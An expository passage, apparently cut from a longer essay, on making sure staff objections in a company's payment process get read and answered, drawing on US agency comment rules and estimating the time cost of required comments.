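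Keeping her original sentence lets a later reader correct the model's form, but only if that reader reads the sentence. The duty to answer objections is meant to ensure that somebody does. As *DOCKET* explains, US agencies that propose a rule must accept "data, views, or arguments" from anyone and answer the significant ones. A company could similarly require its treasurer to reply before releasing a held payment. A reply such as "I phoned the number in our old contract, and the new account is genuine" would settle the matter and show the manager that somebody had read her comment. Without replies, staff may lose interest, like the midwife who kept writing recommendations and never heard back.

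Such a duty can turn into a formality, with the treasurer pasting the same reply under every objection. Someone also has to decide which objections are significant, and could easily dismiss a vague one. The company could check a random sample of the unanswered objections.

If a comment takes 20 seconds to write, asking for one on each of 1,000 requests a day takes more than five and a half hours. Asking for one only on the 30 requests that send money to a new bank account takes ten minutes. That works for risks the company has thought of, but the other 970 requests would still need an optional comment box and a "hold" button for risks it hasn't.
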